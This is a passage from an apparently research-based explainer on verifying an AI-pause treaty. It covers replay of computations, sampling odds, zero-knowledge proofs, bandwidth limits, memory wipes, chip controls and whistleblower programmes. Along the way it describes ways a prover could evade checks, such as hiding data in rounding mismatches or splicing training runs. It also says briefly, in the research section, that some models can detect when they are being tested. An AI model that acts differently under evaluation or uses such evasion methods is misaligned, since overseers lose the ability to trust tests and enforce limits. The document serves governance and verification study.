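The simplest evaluation facility would be a single computer that both governments trust, but nobody knows how to build one. Researchers have shown that a chip manufacturer can plant a fault by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the fault. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

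Cankaya proposes instead that each party bring its own computers. The facility would hold at least three sets from separate suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets would run the same computation on the same data, and no verdict would leave the facility until they agreed. To obtain a false all-clear, the prover would have to corrupt a machine that the verifier supplied. If the verifier tried to smuggle out secrets, its machine would have to send something that the prover's machine had not produced, and the comparison would block it.

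Each party also needs to see what the other's devices send, so they use optical splitters, which are glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of two. A splitter contains no electronics, and either party can inspect it with a microscope. It gives the prover an exact copy of everything the verifier's tap transmits, and the prover can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. A malicious tap might still signal through the timing or shape of its light pulses, so the prover's equipment receives each message and retransmits it. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the message hasn't changed on the way.

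One small leak remains, because a machine that deliberately gives a wrong result can delay a verdict, and each delay can convey one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate.

Re-running a large model's computation takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to certify. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer controls the fast machine and gives it the computation's inputs but not the output the prover claimed. Without that output to copy, a sabotaged machine can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

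All this depends on the different computers not sharing a weakness. An attacker could also build a copy of the system, practise in secret, and use only the attacks that had worked on the copy. Cankaya replies that such an attack would have to get through every layer of defence at once, every time.

### What a random sample can catch

Suppose the verifier replays a share s of all records, chosen at random. The chance that k illicit records all escape is

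(1 − s)^k

At a replay rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability that none of 1,000 illicit records is replayed is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. For 5,000 illicit records, it is below 1 per cent. A replay facility with 1 per cent of the data centre's computing capacity could keep up this rate even if each replay took ten times as much computation as the original.

The formula assumes that the verifier selects each record independently, that the prover can't predict the selection, and that replaying an illicit record always exposes it. If each replay instead has an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing an illicit record, the effective rate is 0.05 per cent.

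| Illicit records | All escape, if replay always exposes them | All escape, if replay exposes half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 8% |

Both columns fall quickly because each record is a separate chance of discovery. That would not be true if all the illicit records shared a disguise. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspection software can't detect a particular trick at all. A prover that uses the trick on every illicit record then has at least a 10 per cent chance of escaping, however many records it hides and however many the inspectors replay.

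The size of a record matters just as much. A prover that packs 1,000 illicit computations into ten large records has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one that fits a whole training run into a single record has a 99.9 per cent chance. Sampling therefore needs a limit on how much computation one record may contain. With that limit, a prover gains little even if 1,000 small computations go undetected.

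Where the agreement permits some training, a prover could also join pieces of different runs and present them as a single run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that random sampling would probably miss this, since the record is false only at the joins. If a record of a million training steps has five false joins, a 0.1 per cent sample has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one of them. The verifier would need other rules to exclude this, such as requiring the data to come in a verifiably random order.

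The verifier can replay a fixed number of records instead of a fixed share. If a proportion p of all records is illicit, n random replays find at least one illicit record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 replays without a problem give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of records are illicit. The number needed doesn't depend on the data centre's size, which keeps the work of checking small. But 0.1 per cent of a huge data centre's work is a lot of computing, so a government that worries about the absolute size of a secret project would have to replay more records as the data centre grows.

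### Why the same computation can give different answers

A replay is most useful when an honest prover's computation gives exactly the same answer the second time. On AI chips it often doesn't, even with the same model, prompt and random seed, because the chips round intermediate results and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Producing one token takes billions of such operations, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

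If the verifier tolerates small mismatches, the prover can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could still hide about 0.1 bits per token even when the verifier also checks the random seeds. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that comes to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls every answer, but the leak is far larger than the others they consider. Faked hardware failures, for example, would carry about one kilobit a day.

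Developers can remove the mismatches with software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, but the company reports a slowdown of around 5 per cent in its own production training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. Other companies' systems may not match these figures.

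The prover could also leave its software alone and record the conditions under which each computation ran. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested this on several Nvidia chips with two widely used open-source inference programs. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. Two cards of the same model also gave identical results, and the contents of the other requests in a batch made no difference. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. Only the batch size changes from prompt to prompt, so the prover would have to log one extra whole number for each pass through the model.

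The verifier doesn't necessarily need the prover's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips bit by bit, and confirmed that it works on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Exact replay makes rounding errors useful as evidence, because if a prover misreports its hardware or batch size, the last digits of its results won't match the replay. The experiments didn't include Huawei's chips or the leading companies' private software, and a treaty with China would have to cover both. The program is a proof of concept, and Cankaya hasn't optimised it for speed.

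### Why training is harder to replay

A rounding difference in inference affects one answer. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to reproduce chips' rounding behaviour, points out that small differences can build up over a training run and produce a different model, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Training also spreads each step over many chips, which add up their results across a network, and the order of those additions also affects the result.

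Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the overhead of exactly repeatable training at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. The overhead can be much higher when developers split individual layers of a model between chips, because the existing settings for repeatable training cut the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné and colleagues propose writing new software to avoid this loss.

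Records of training are bulkier as well. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. The enclosure might have to surround the whole training cluster, because otherwise the taps would have to handle the internal links, which are much faster than the cables to the outside.

A pause avoids part of this difficulty, because most declared chips would be allowed to do only inference. The verifier can then check whether approved inference accounts for all the traffic, without re-running any training. But the MIRI draft and Plan A both allow some training, so both would eventually need a way to check it.

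### Whose computer does the replay

Inspection and secrecy conflict most directly in the evaluation facility, where the verifier's computer processes the prover's unencrypted data. The three-computer design is meant to contain the risk of exposing that data. A simpler facility would use only one party's hardware, and what the verifier could learn would depend on whose hardware it was.

On hardware that the verifier trusts, it can be sure which program ran. This makes for a strong check if the agreement lists approved models and inference software, as Plan A intends, because the verifier only has to confirm that the replay uses an approved combination. Without a list, the verifier would have to judge from a program's code whether it trains a model. Rice's theorem, from computer science, implies that no method can do this correctly for every possible program, so the parties would have to restrict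 what kinds of program operators may run or accept some false alarms.

The verifier's machine might leak the prover's secrets. Physical isolation could plausibly limit such leaks to around a kilobit a second. At that speed, stealing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 years. But a valuable training method might fit into 10 kilobytes, which would take 80 seconds, and a sensitive prompt is even shorter. Cankaya accepts that even a leak of a few bits from this facility could matter. However, the facility might be as small as three server racks, so guards could protect it much more closely than a whole data centre.

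If the replay runs on hardware that the prover trusts, no foreign machine handles the prover's secrets. The verifier sees commitments to the inputs and outputs and can check how large they are and how much computing the task took, but it can't read the program. A prover could therefore label a task as inference and run something else, as long as the replay gave the same output. The verifier has to rule out training from these measurements alone.

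*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes other arrangements, in which the two sides divide control over the replay. The prover might rerun the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier might rerun it inside one that the prover controls. The verifier also measures how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each output, rather than simply passing or failing the replay. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for hidden results from another computation. An honest prover whose replays are slightly inexact would therefore not fail automatically, but the verifier would know how much information could be escaping.

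### Tasks too small for training

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) describes a way to rule out training without reading the program. A data centre's work is compartmentalised if its traffic divides into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and little computing. The prover commits in advance to specific model weights and inference code. When the verifier picks a task, the prover must reproduce its output using only those weights, that code and the recorded input, within the limits on task size and computing.

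Inference fits easily, since even a million-token prompt is only about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens is roughly a million times too large in both data and computing. The prover might try to cut the run into pieces that each look like an ordinary request, but every piece changes the model, and the next piece has to start from the changed version. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the weights and other values that training carries from step to step would take up 10 to 20 terabytes. Because these values aren't part of the fixed set, they would have to enter as input, and they are five to ten million times the size of the million-token prompt.

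Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade them. The large margin supports this, since even compressing the data a thousandfold would not be enough. But the argument depends on how much data training has to carry from one step to the next, so a method that needed to carry far less would weaken it. The fixed set also has to stay fixed, because an operator who could replace the weights every hour without a check could include an hour's worth of training in each replacement.

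Compartmentalisation could also let a secret project do most of its work in declared data centres. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers train it on the attempts that score well. Making the attempts is ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes developers who use the verified 95 per cent of their compute to generate attempts and keep the other 5 per cent hidden. Every attempt would pass replay, because the declared model produced it. To prevent this, the verifier would have to judge what the outputs were for or restrict how much data the declared chips can exchange with the outside.

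### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might remove the need for the verifier's computer to handle the prover's data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation took place as stated without revealing its private contents. The prover could show that a committed model turned a committed prompt into a committed answer, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. Most current systems still reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.

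Proving every token would take far too much compute. In an experiment on tiny models, proving that a token came from the committed model took more than a million times as long as computing the token. But the prover can wait for the verifier's random challenges and prove only the chosen tokens. If a data centre set aside 0.1 per cent of its compute for proofs, it could prove one token in every billion. A prover could then expect to produce something like a billion false tokens before a challenge exposed it. At a few bytes each, they would carry a few gigabytes of hidden data.

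Specialists in zero-knowledge proofs objected to this estimate, saying that a proof about one token has to cover all the text before it, which would multiply the computation by about 10,000 for a 10,000-token conversation. The prover might avoid this by committing to the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens, so that each proof covers only one new step. But a false step could then hide data in the stored results as well as in the token. Kimi K3 stores roughly 30 kilobytes a step, which raises the total amount of data that could be hidden from a few gigabytes to tens of terabytes. Thirty terabytes would hold about thirty copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. But it would go much less far in training, which may need thousands of model-sized updates unless developers compress them.

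The overhead for realistic models may be well below a millionfold. zkLLM, a system designed for language models, needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass itself should take such a chip less than a second, so the overhead is probably in the thousands. Cankaya applies the 803-second figure to a data centre with 200,000 chips and about 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the chips only produced proofs, they could cover about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. A day without a failed proof would give 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the inference broke the rules. If the illicit requests were of ordinary size, they would occupy at most 56 chips. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, assuming zkLLM's trend continues.

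zkLLM achieves this speed partly by proving a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Its outputs differ slightly from those of the real model, which brings back the problem of inexact replay. In tests on several models, such differences left room for about 0.3 hidden bits per token. The tiny-model experiment avoided this by proving the chip's exact arithmetic, at roughly ten times the cost. Programming mistakes are a further risk. Developers of proof systems have repeatedly left out a necessary condition, which allows a dishonest prover to produce a valid-looking proof of a false statement.

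Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, but argue that a different design could keep the extra cost to the developer's training run below 10 per cent. The developer would publish hashes of selected intermediate results during the run. When the verifier challenged a step, the developer would run it again on ordinary chips, and the proof system would check randomly chosen parts of the calculation against the hashes. The 10 per cent figure is lower partly because it leaves out the cost of generating the proofs afterwards. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. Their design also covers only the first stage of training for models that use all their weights on every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement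 learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, although developers increasingly rely on both to build frontier systems.

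## Limiting what declared chips can be used for

Governments could also remove something that large training runs need, such as fast connections between chips, without examining what a data centre computes. A prover that relies on replay has to account for nearly all of its chips' time, because any gap in the records could hide training. Scher and Thiergart point out that limits on connections avoid this burden. If a group of chips can't exchange data quickly with other groups, it can't have contributed much to a large training run, whatever it was computing.

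In the covert-activity discount, such limits mainly raise S, because a government that cheats in its declared data centres makes slower progress. How much slowing is worthwhile depends on how many chips are hidden elsewhere. If a share h of a country's chips is hidden, and the limits slow training on the rest by a factor of k, the most capacity the country could put into a secret project, as a share of its total, is

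h + (1 − h)/k

With 1 per cent of the chips hidden, a tenfold slowdown leaves about 11 per cent, a hundredfold slowdown 2 per cent and a thousandfold slowdown 1.1 per cent. A slowdown of more than a hundredfold gains little in this case, because by then the hidden chips already supply half of what remains.

### How much data training moves

Developers train many copies of a model at once, each on a different part of the data. Each copy computes a change to every weight, and the copies combine these changes after every step. Copies that only serve users don't need to communicate with one another. They take in prompts and send out answers, which are mostly text.

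One update to a model with a trillion weights is a terabyte at one byte per weight. Nvidia's BlueField-4, a current network card, carries up to 800 gigabits a second and could move that update in 10 seconds. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second (MB/s), the transfer would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If a training step otherwise takes about 10 seconds, the limit slows training by a factor of roughly 10,000.

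AI data centres usually have one network that joins the racks for training and another that carries prompts and answers. Plan A would physically remove the training network. That alone wouldn't slow training much, because training could move to the other network, which is perhaps a quarter as fast. Inspectors would also have to limit the traffic on that network.

Early discussion of how low that limit could go relied on rough guesses about how much data inference would move. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two connected servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while answering text prompts moved about 10 kilobytes. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second in bursts. Short videos needed less because the chips spent longer computing each one. A limit of 1 megabyte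 a second would have allowed all three kinds of inference. Loading the model at the start exceeded that limit, so operators would need a separate, supervised way to bring in approved models.

The test used only four chips, while a production system may spread one model over dozens. The monitor was also software on the prover's own machines, a setup Sarbakysh and Moskvin call "trivially spoofable". A physical limiter on the cable would be harder to fool, and engineers have prototyped one for single server trays. Each government could install its own limiter in series on the same cable, so that neither had to trust the other's device. The limiters only count bytes, so the traffic can stay encrypted.

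Estimates for full-sized racks differ widely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. The post starts from Google's traffic in late 2025, which was about 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100e. For a rack of 100 H100e, that averages about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second. Some of Google's chips were presumably training models, so the racks serving users must have carried more than the average.

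*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, a startup that tests verification methods, estimates that a fully loaded rack of 72 newer chips could read about 450,000 tokens a second and write 100,000. Text at that rate takes 5 to 6 MB/s, including overhead, and prompts full of images could take up to 60 MB/s. Lucid Computing recommends limiting traffic to 125 MB/s so that honest operators never notice the limit. Models that process live video or control robots might need even more.

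### Training with less communication

Developers have commercial reasons to make training less dependent on fast connections, because that would let them train a model across distant data centres. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups average their changes only occasionally. Averaging every 500 steps means 500 times fewer exchanges than averaging after every step. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so longer gaps produce a worse model (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026).

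When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their two servers, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s. But they tested only a basic version, and a developer who expected monitoring would try to make the traffic less conspicuous. A hard limit on traffic would apply whether or not anyone detected the bursts, but how much it slows training depends on how small developers can make the updates.

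*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, a method in which copies of a model exchange updates infrequently and compress them heavily. The largest published run of this kind, *Covenant-72B* (2026), used it to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, and compression made each update about 146 times smaller than at four bytes per weight. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, but those models are old (Llama 2 dates from 2023), and the comparison doesn't include the same model trained in the usual way.

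If the method worked equally well for a trillion weights, each update would shrink to about 27 gigabytes, and the racks would compute for about five minutes between exchanges. The table shows how this would change the limits above, assuming the racks stop computing while they exchange data.

| Limit per rack | Time to send a full update (1 TB) | Time to send a compressed update (27 GB) | Slowdown with compression |
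|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 3 days | about 900-fold |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 8 hours | about 90-fold |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | about 10-fold |
| 125 MB/s | 2 hours | 4 minutes | less than 2-fold |

Compression thus reduces the slowdown at 10 MB/s from 10,000-fold to tenfold. By the earlier formula, a country that hid 1 per cent of its chips could then have 11 times as much capacity for secret training as the hidden chips alone provide. A limit of 1 MB/s would still restrict secret training strongly, but it would leave much less room for images and video.

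Nobody has published a test of these methods at frontier scale. Rahman (2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*) estimates that the 72-billion-weight run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about half the MIRI draft's ceiling and less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025. The run used about 20 copies, whereas a frontier data centre under such limits would need thousands. In Rahman's simulations, the largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data, which leaves 15 to 90 per cent of the computation useful, depending on the run. Rahman extrapolated those figures from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

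The simulations also show that a stricter limit raises hardware costs sharply. At 100 megabits a second (12.5 MB/s), hardware for a run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much as it would in one data centre. At a tenth of that speed, it costs about 90 times as much again. Rahman modelled clusters of no more than 16 H100e. A full rack would finish its share of the computing sooner and spend more of its time waiting for data, so the same limit should slow it more.

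Other writers doubt that such limits will last. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) judges their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training. The doubts are strongest for hidden clusters. Rahman considers it infeasible to limit their bandwidth, since ordinary broadband is fast enough for them and there are too many customers to audit. Inspectors in a declared data centre, however, control the cables and could set the limit well below broadband speeds.

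### Limiting memory as well as bandwidth

Lucid Computing accepts a loose bandwidth limit because its design also restricts memory. Training a model takes roughly 6 to 10 times as much fast memory as running it. If each rack has only enough memory to run the largest approved model, a much larger model won't fit in one rack during training. DiLoCo doesn't help much in that case, because each copy of the model spans many racks, and those racks have to exchange data at every step. A router also sends each incoming request to a random rack, which makes it hard for one rack to send data to a specific other rack.

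For a model of 60 trillion weights, ten times the company's estimate of the current frontier, one copy in training would need at least 36 racks. The company estimates that the restrictions would multiply the chips or time needed by at least 350. An AI model produced that analysis, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to break it. According to the analysis, the multiple could fall to about 25 if operators could choose which racks share a router. Auditors would therefore have to assign the racks at random and reshuffle them from time to time.

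The design does not cover models small enough to train inside one rack. By Lucid Computing's figures, a single rack performs about 2.9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, so it would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 40 days without sending any training data to another rack. Bandwidth limits therefore suit a pause that forbids models larger than today's, but they can't enforce a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's on racks of this size.

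Reinforcement learning is another gap, since declared chips can generate the attempts a model learns from while hidden chips do the training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that, because of this gap, the verification prototypes available when it was written would hardly slow AI development. It describes three stronger measures, any one of which would probably defeat current training methods. The first is replay accurate enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the output could carry hidden data. The second is wiping the racks' memory every few minutes. The third is proof that approved work takes up more than 95 per cent of a rack's computing or memory capacity. The verifier would re-run declared requests, measure what they need and compare the total with the rack's capacity. Chips that generate text often use less than half their arithmetic capacity, so a proof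 based on computing would require operators to fill the rest with pointless calculations.

### Wiping memory

A training run has to keep its changing weights somewhere, so erasing a rack's memory destroys any secret progress stored there. The verifier needs evidence that the prover erased it. Computer scientists developed proofs of erasure for small internet-connected devices that might contain malware. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) found in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that these proofs were feasible on such devices, although they took several seconds on slow ones.

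*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, applies the idea to AI servers. The verifier sends a random seed, and the prover uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to read a number from memory but too short to recalculate it. If the answers are right, the numbers leave almost no room in memory for anything else. The prover has to fill all of a system's memory at the same time, because otherwise it could move hidden data from one part to another.

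The proof covers only that moment. Afterwards the operator reloads the approved model through a fast, supervised channel, while anything unapproved has to return through the limited cable. Wipes therefore make the bandwidth limit more effective. Compression lets a secret run send each small change using little data, but after a wipe the rack must receive all the changes since the start of training, which together may be nearly as large as the model. At 10 MB/s, a trillion one-byte weights take 28 hours to return, so a daily wipe could prevent a run of that size from resuming.

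Smaller models can be reloaded sooner after a memory wipe. A 3-gigabyte model would take about eight hours at 100 kilobytes a second, which is why *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wipes every few minutes. Each wipe would also have to cover more than 99.99 per cent of memory, since a one-gigabyte model takes up only about 0.005 per cent of the memory in a large rack.

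Amodo Design's first results are far from that frequency. The firm first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2 gigabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, along with an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could calculate the numbers. Extrapolating from that speed gives about 43 minutes to wipe one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding the drives.

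The widely quoted figure of 24 hours comes from the time needed to fill the drives. Amodo Design filled a single one-terabyte drive in an hour and 35 minutes. Its advertised speed was 4,000 MB/s, but it averaged about 170 MB/s once its fast cache was full. Filling 15 such drives one after another would take about a day. The firm hasn't timed a wipe of a complete GB200 system. Newer drives, or writing to several at once, could make the wipe considerably faster.

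It is less clear how much data would survive a wipe. Flash drives contain spare capacity that the computer can't normally reach but a determined prover might. One reader calculated from Amodo Design's figures that a rack would have about 110 terabytes of it, enough for more than a hundred copies of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. The firm expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped by using a minimal operating system, but that figure doesn't seem to include the spare capacity. Moving the drives out of the inference racks would largely solve both problems, and the firm plans to study data centres built that way. A 43-minute wipe would then take up 3 per cent of a rack's time if done once a day, or more than a third if done every two hours, not counting the time to reload the model.

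### Controls built into the chips

Chips could also help monitor and enforce limits themselves. A chip could confirm its rough location by answering timed signals, report how many operations it has performed, or send samples of its memory for comparison with declared records. Under a licensing system, a chip would work for a set period or amount of computing, then stop unless an authority renewed its licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to control connections between chips. Manufacturers could build chips into fixed groups, with fast links within each group and very slow links to chips outside it, or give each chip an adjustable cap on how many others it can connect to.

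Like the location check, these reports depend on a secret key inside the chip. According to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, current chips aren't designed to protect that key from a well-resourced attacker. The manufacturer might also keep a copy. Chinese inspectors could hardly rule out that Nvidia had given keys to an American operator, and American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei. With licences, the authority holds the signing key, so a cheating operator would try to alter the chip to run without a licence.

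Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a second, simpler processor beside each AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The second processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce the licence. They estimate that this might take a couple of years to develop, compared with three to five for building equivalent security into the AI chip. If it worked, inspectors would no longer need to know where each chip was. But both governments would have to trust the processor and the enclosure, which is also the difficulty with a shared replay computer.

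Chips already sold are a separate problem. Some, such as the H100, can shield a computation from the machine's operator, but it is unclear how well that protection would withstand an attack by a state. Adding sealed enclosures to the rest would mean physical work on millions of chips, and a government would not submit the ones it was hiding. A pause could also prolong the problem, because old chips would remain a large share of the total for longer if factories made fewer new ones.

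Manufacturers could instead make chips that are useful for inference but very poor at training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to four years. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but developers could probably adapt some of them for training, so a treaty would need chips designed to prevent that. This approach, too, would not restrict chips that already exist.

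### Switching chips off

The simplest check is to cut power to the chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify a shutdown within a year. Inspectors would disconnect the main and backup supplies, then monitor the site's power consumption, its generators and possibly its heat, without needing to see any code, weights or customer data. However, the owner can't use the chips at all, even for permitted inference, and anything else that shares the building's power may lose it too.

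| Method | Useful computing given up | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits | Little for text, more for images and video | Training inside one rack, and reinforcement learning that uses hidden chips |
| Daily memory wipes | About 3 per cent if the racks contain no drives, plus reloading time | Training small enough to finish or reload between wipes |
| Controls built into chips | Probably little once installed | Training on older chips, or on chips whose security an operator has broken |
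| Verified power-off | All of it | Training on other chips, or on the same ones if the owner reconnects them |

The costs in the first three rows are estimates, since nobody has run these methods in a full-sized data centre. Scher and Thiergart see power-off as a measure for emergencies and transitions. At the start of a pause, for example, governments could switch off the racks that had no limiters yet and reconnect each rack once inspectors had fitted its limiters.

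## Checking researchers and their work

Controls on chips become less effective as algorithms improve. Alexander warns in *Introducing Plan A* that once people can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, governments could no longer make a deal that doesn't rely on trust, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A long pause therefore also depends on limiting some kinds of research, and on whether inspectors can tell what researchers are doing.

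The research itself can take very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100e, or around 10^21 operations. A cluster at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e performs that many operations in about two days, so much of the research behind these models would have fitted on hardware that the draft exempts from monitoring.

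But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. To learn whether its ideas work in a frontier model, a secret team would eventually need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. How much a shortage of compute holds back research is not publicly known, and estimates differ. If the shortage is a severe constraint, the chip rules already prevent much of the research that a ban would.

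### What MIRI would restrict

Scher asks how governments could verify a ban on AI research and leaves open exactly what the ban should cover. Scher's examples are research that makes frontier or general-purpose AI more capable and, possibly, the design of better AI chips. A treaty might also ban work on decentralised training, because it would help people evade the limits on chips. Researchers could continue less dangerous work in neighbouring areas, but under monitoring. These boundaries would be difficult to draw because no one can easily predict what a piece of research will lead to.

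Scher lists 28 measures, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them. Eight target covert projects, and twelve target declared organisations, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three would slow the spread of capable models, algorithms and data. A declared company might have to submit research plans in advance, let an AI system screen all its code, and give inspectors permanent desks in its offices. To find covert projects, investigators could search homes and computers with an international warrant, or pose as recruiters for a secret laboratory and see who accepts.

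One of the most useful checks would be for inspectors to review the code of any permitted training run in a declared data centre for methods that nobody knew before the pause. A secret team that had found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would want to train a large model with it, and most large clusters would be monitored. If the review worked, the team could use its discovery only on hidden chips. That would raise S, the value of pausing while the rival cheats, even if inspectors never found the team.

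Scher has less confidence in several other measures. Signed statements from employees that no banned research is under way are cheap, but they wouldn't work against a highly competent adversary. Requiring companies to keep records and produce them on request is less intrusive than stationing auditors there, but gives weaker evidence. Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains in ability, but these tests can only show where to investigate further. Nobody can reliably predict how able a model should be, some models can now detect when they are being tested, and a secret project wouldn't submit its models at all.

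The threat of prison would deter many researchers, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. This is more reassuring about companies and academics than about governments, because a government running its own secret project could promise its researchers immunity and pay for everything, and a rival fears this kind of project most.

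### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People who work on a secret project can reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes learning from them through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice something, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

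The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each of them has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 92 per cent if 500 people know, but about 10 per cent if only 20 do. A government would also choose those 20 for their loyalty, making exposure less likely still.

A government can also stop its employees from reaching an inspector. Encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer is compromised or who is typing in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues propose that each government regularly send employees to a nearby office that the other side has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation wouldn't identify an informant. TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees, so only those most likely to know something would go.

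At the office, employees could read their government's declarations about their own work and report anything false. In one arrangement, an inspector and a representative of the employer are both in the room, but neither can see the screen, so the inspector doesn't learn the employer's secrets. Having employees check the declarations partly overcomes compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only a small part of a project. An engineer who has never heard of a secret laboratory may still know that a cluster was not doing what the declaration claims.

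A cheating government might leave researchers out or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the people it sends with the names on published papers and check whether they know what their jobs require. Each impostor would also be another person who could expose the deception. Even so, Baker and colleagues doubt that these measures would defeat a determined state with enough loyal staff.

Rewards could encourage people to report violations. The American Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends giving AI whistleblowers a similar share of penalties. It found that financial incentives had played a role in 27 per cent of its cases, although rewards were rarely available. A share of penalties works less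 well when the violator is a government, which may never pay a fine, so a treaty would probably need its own reward fund. Whoever runs the fund would also have to confirm each report before paying, because rewards attract false accusations.

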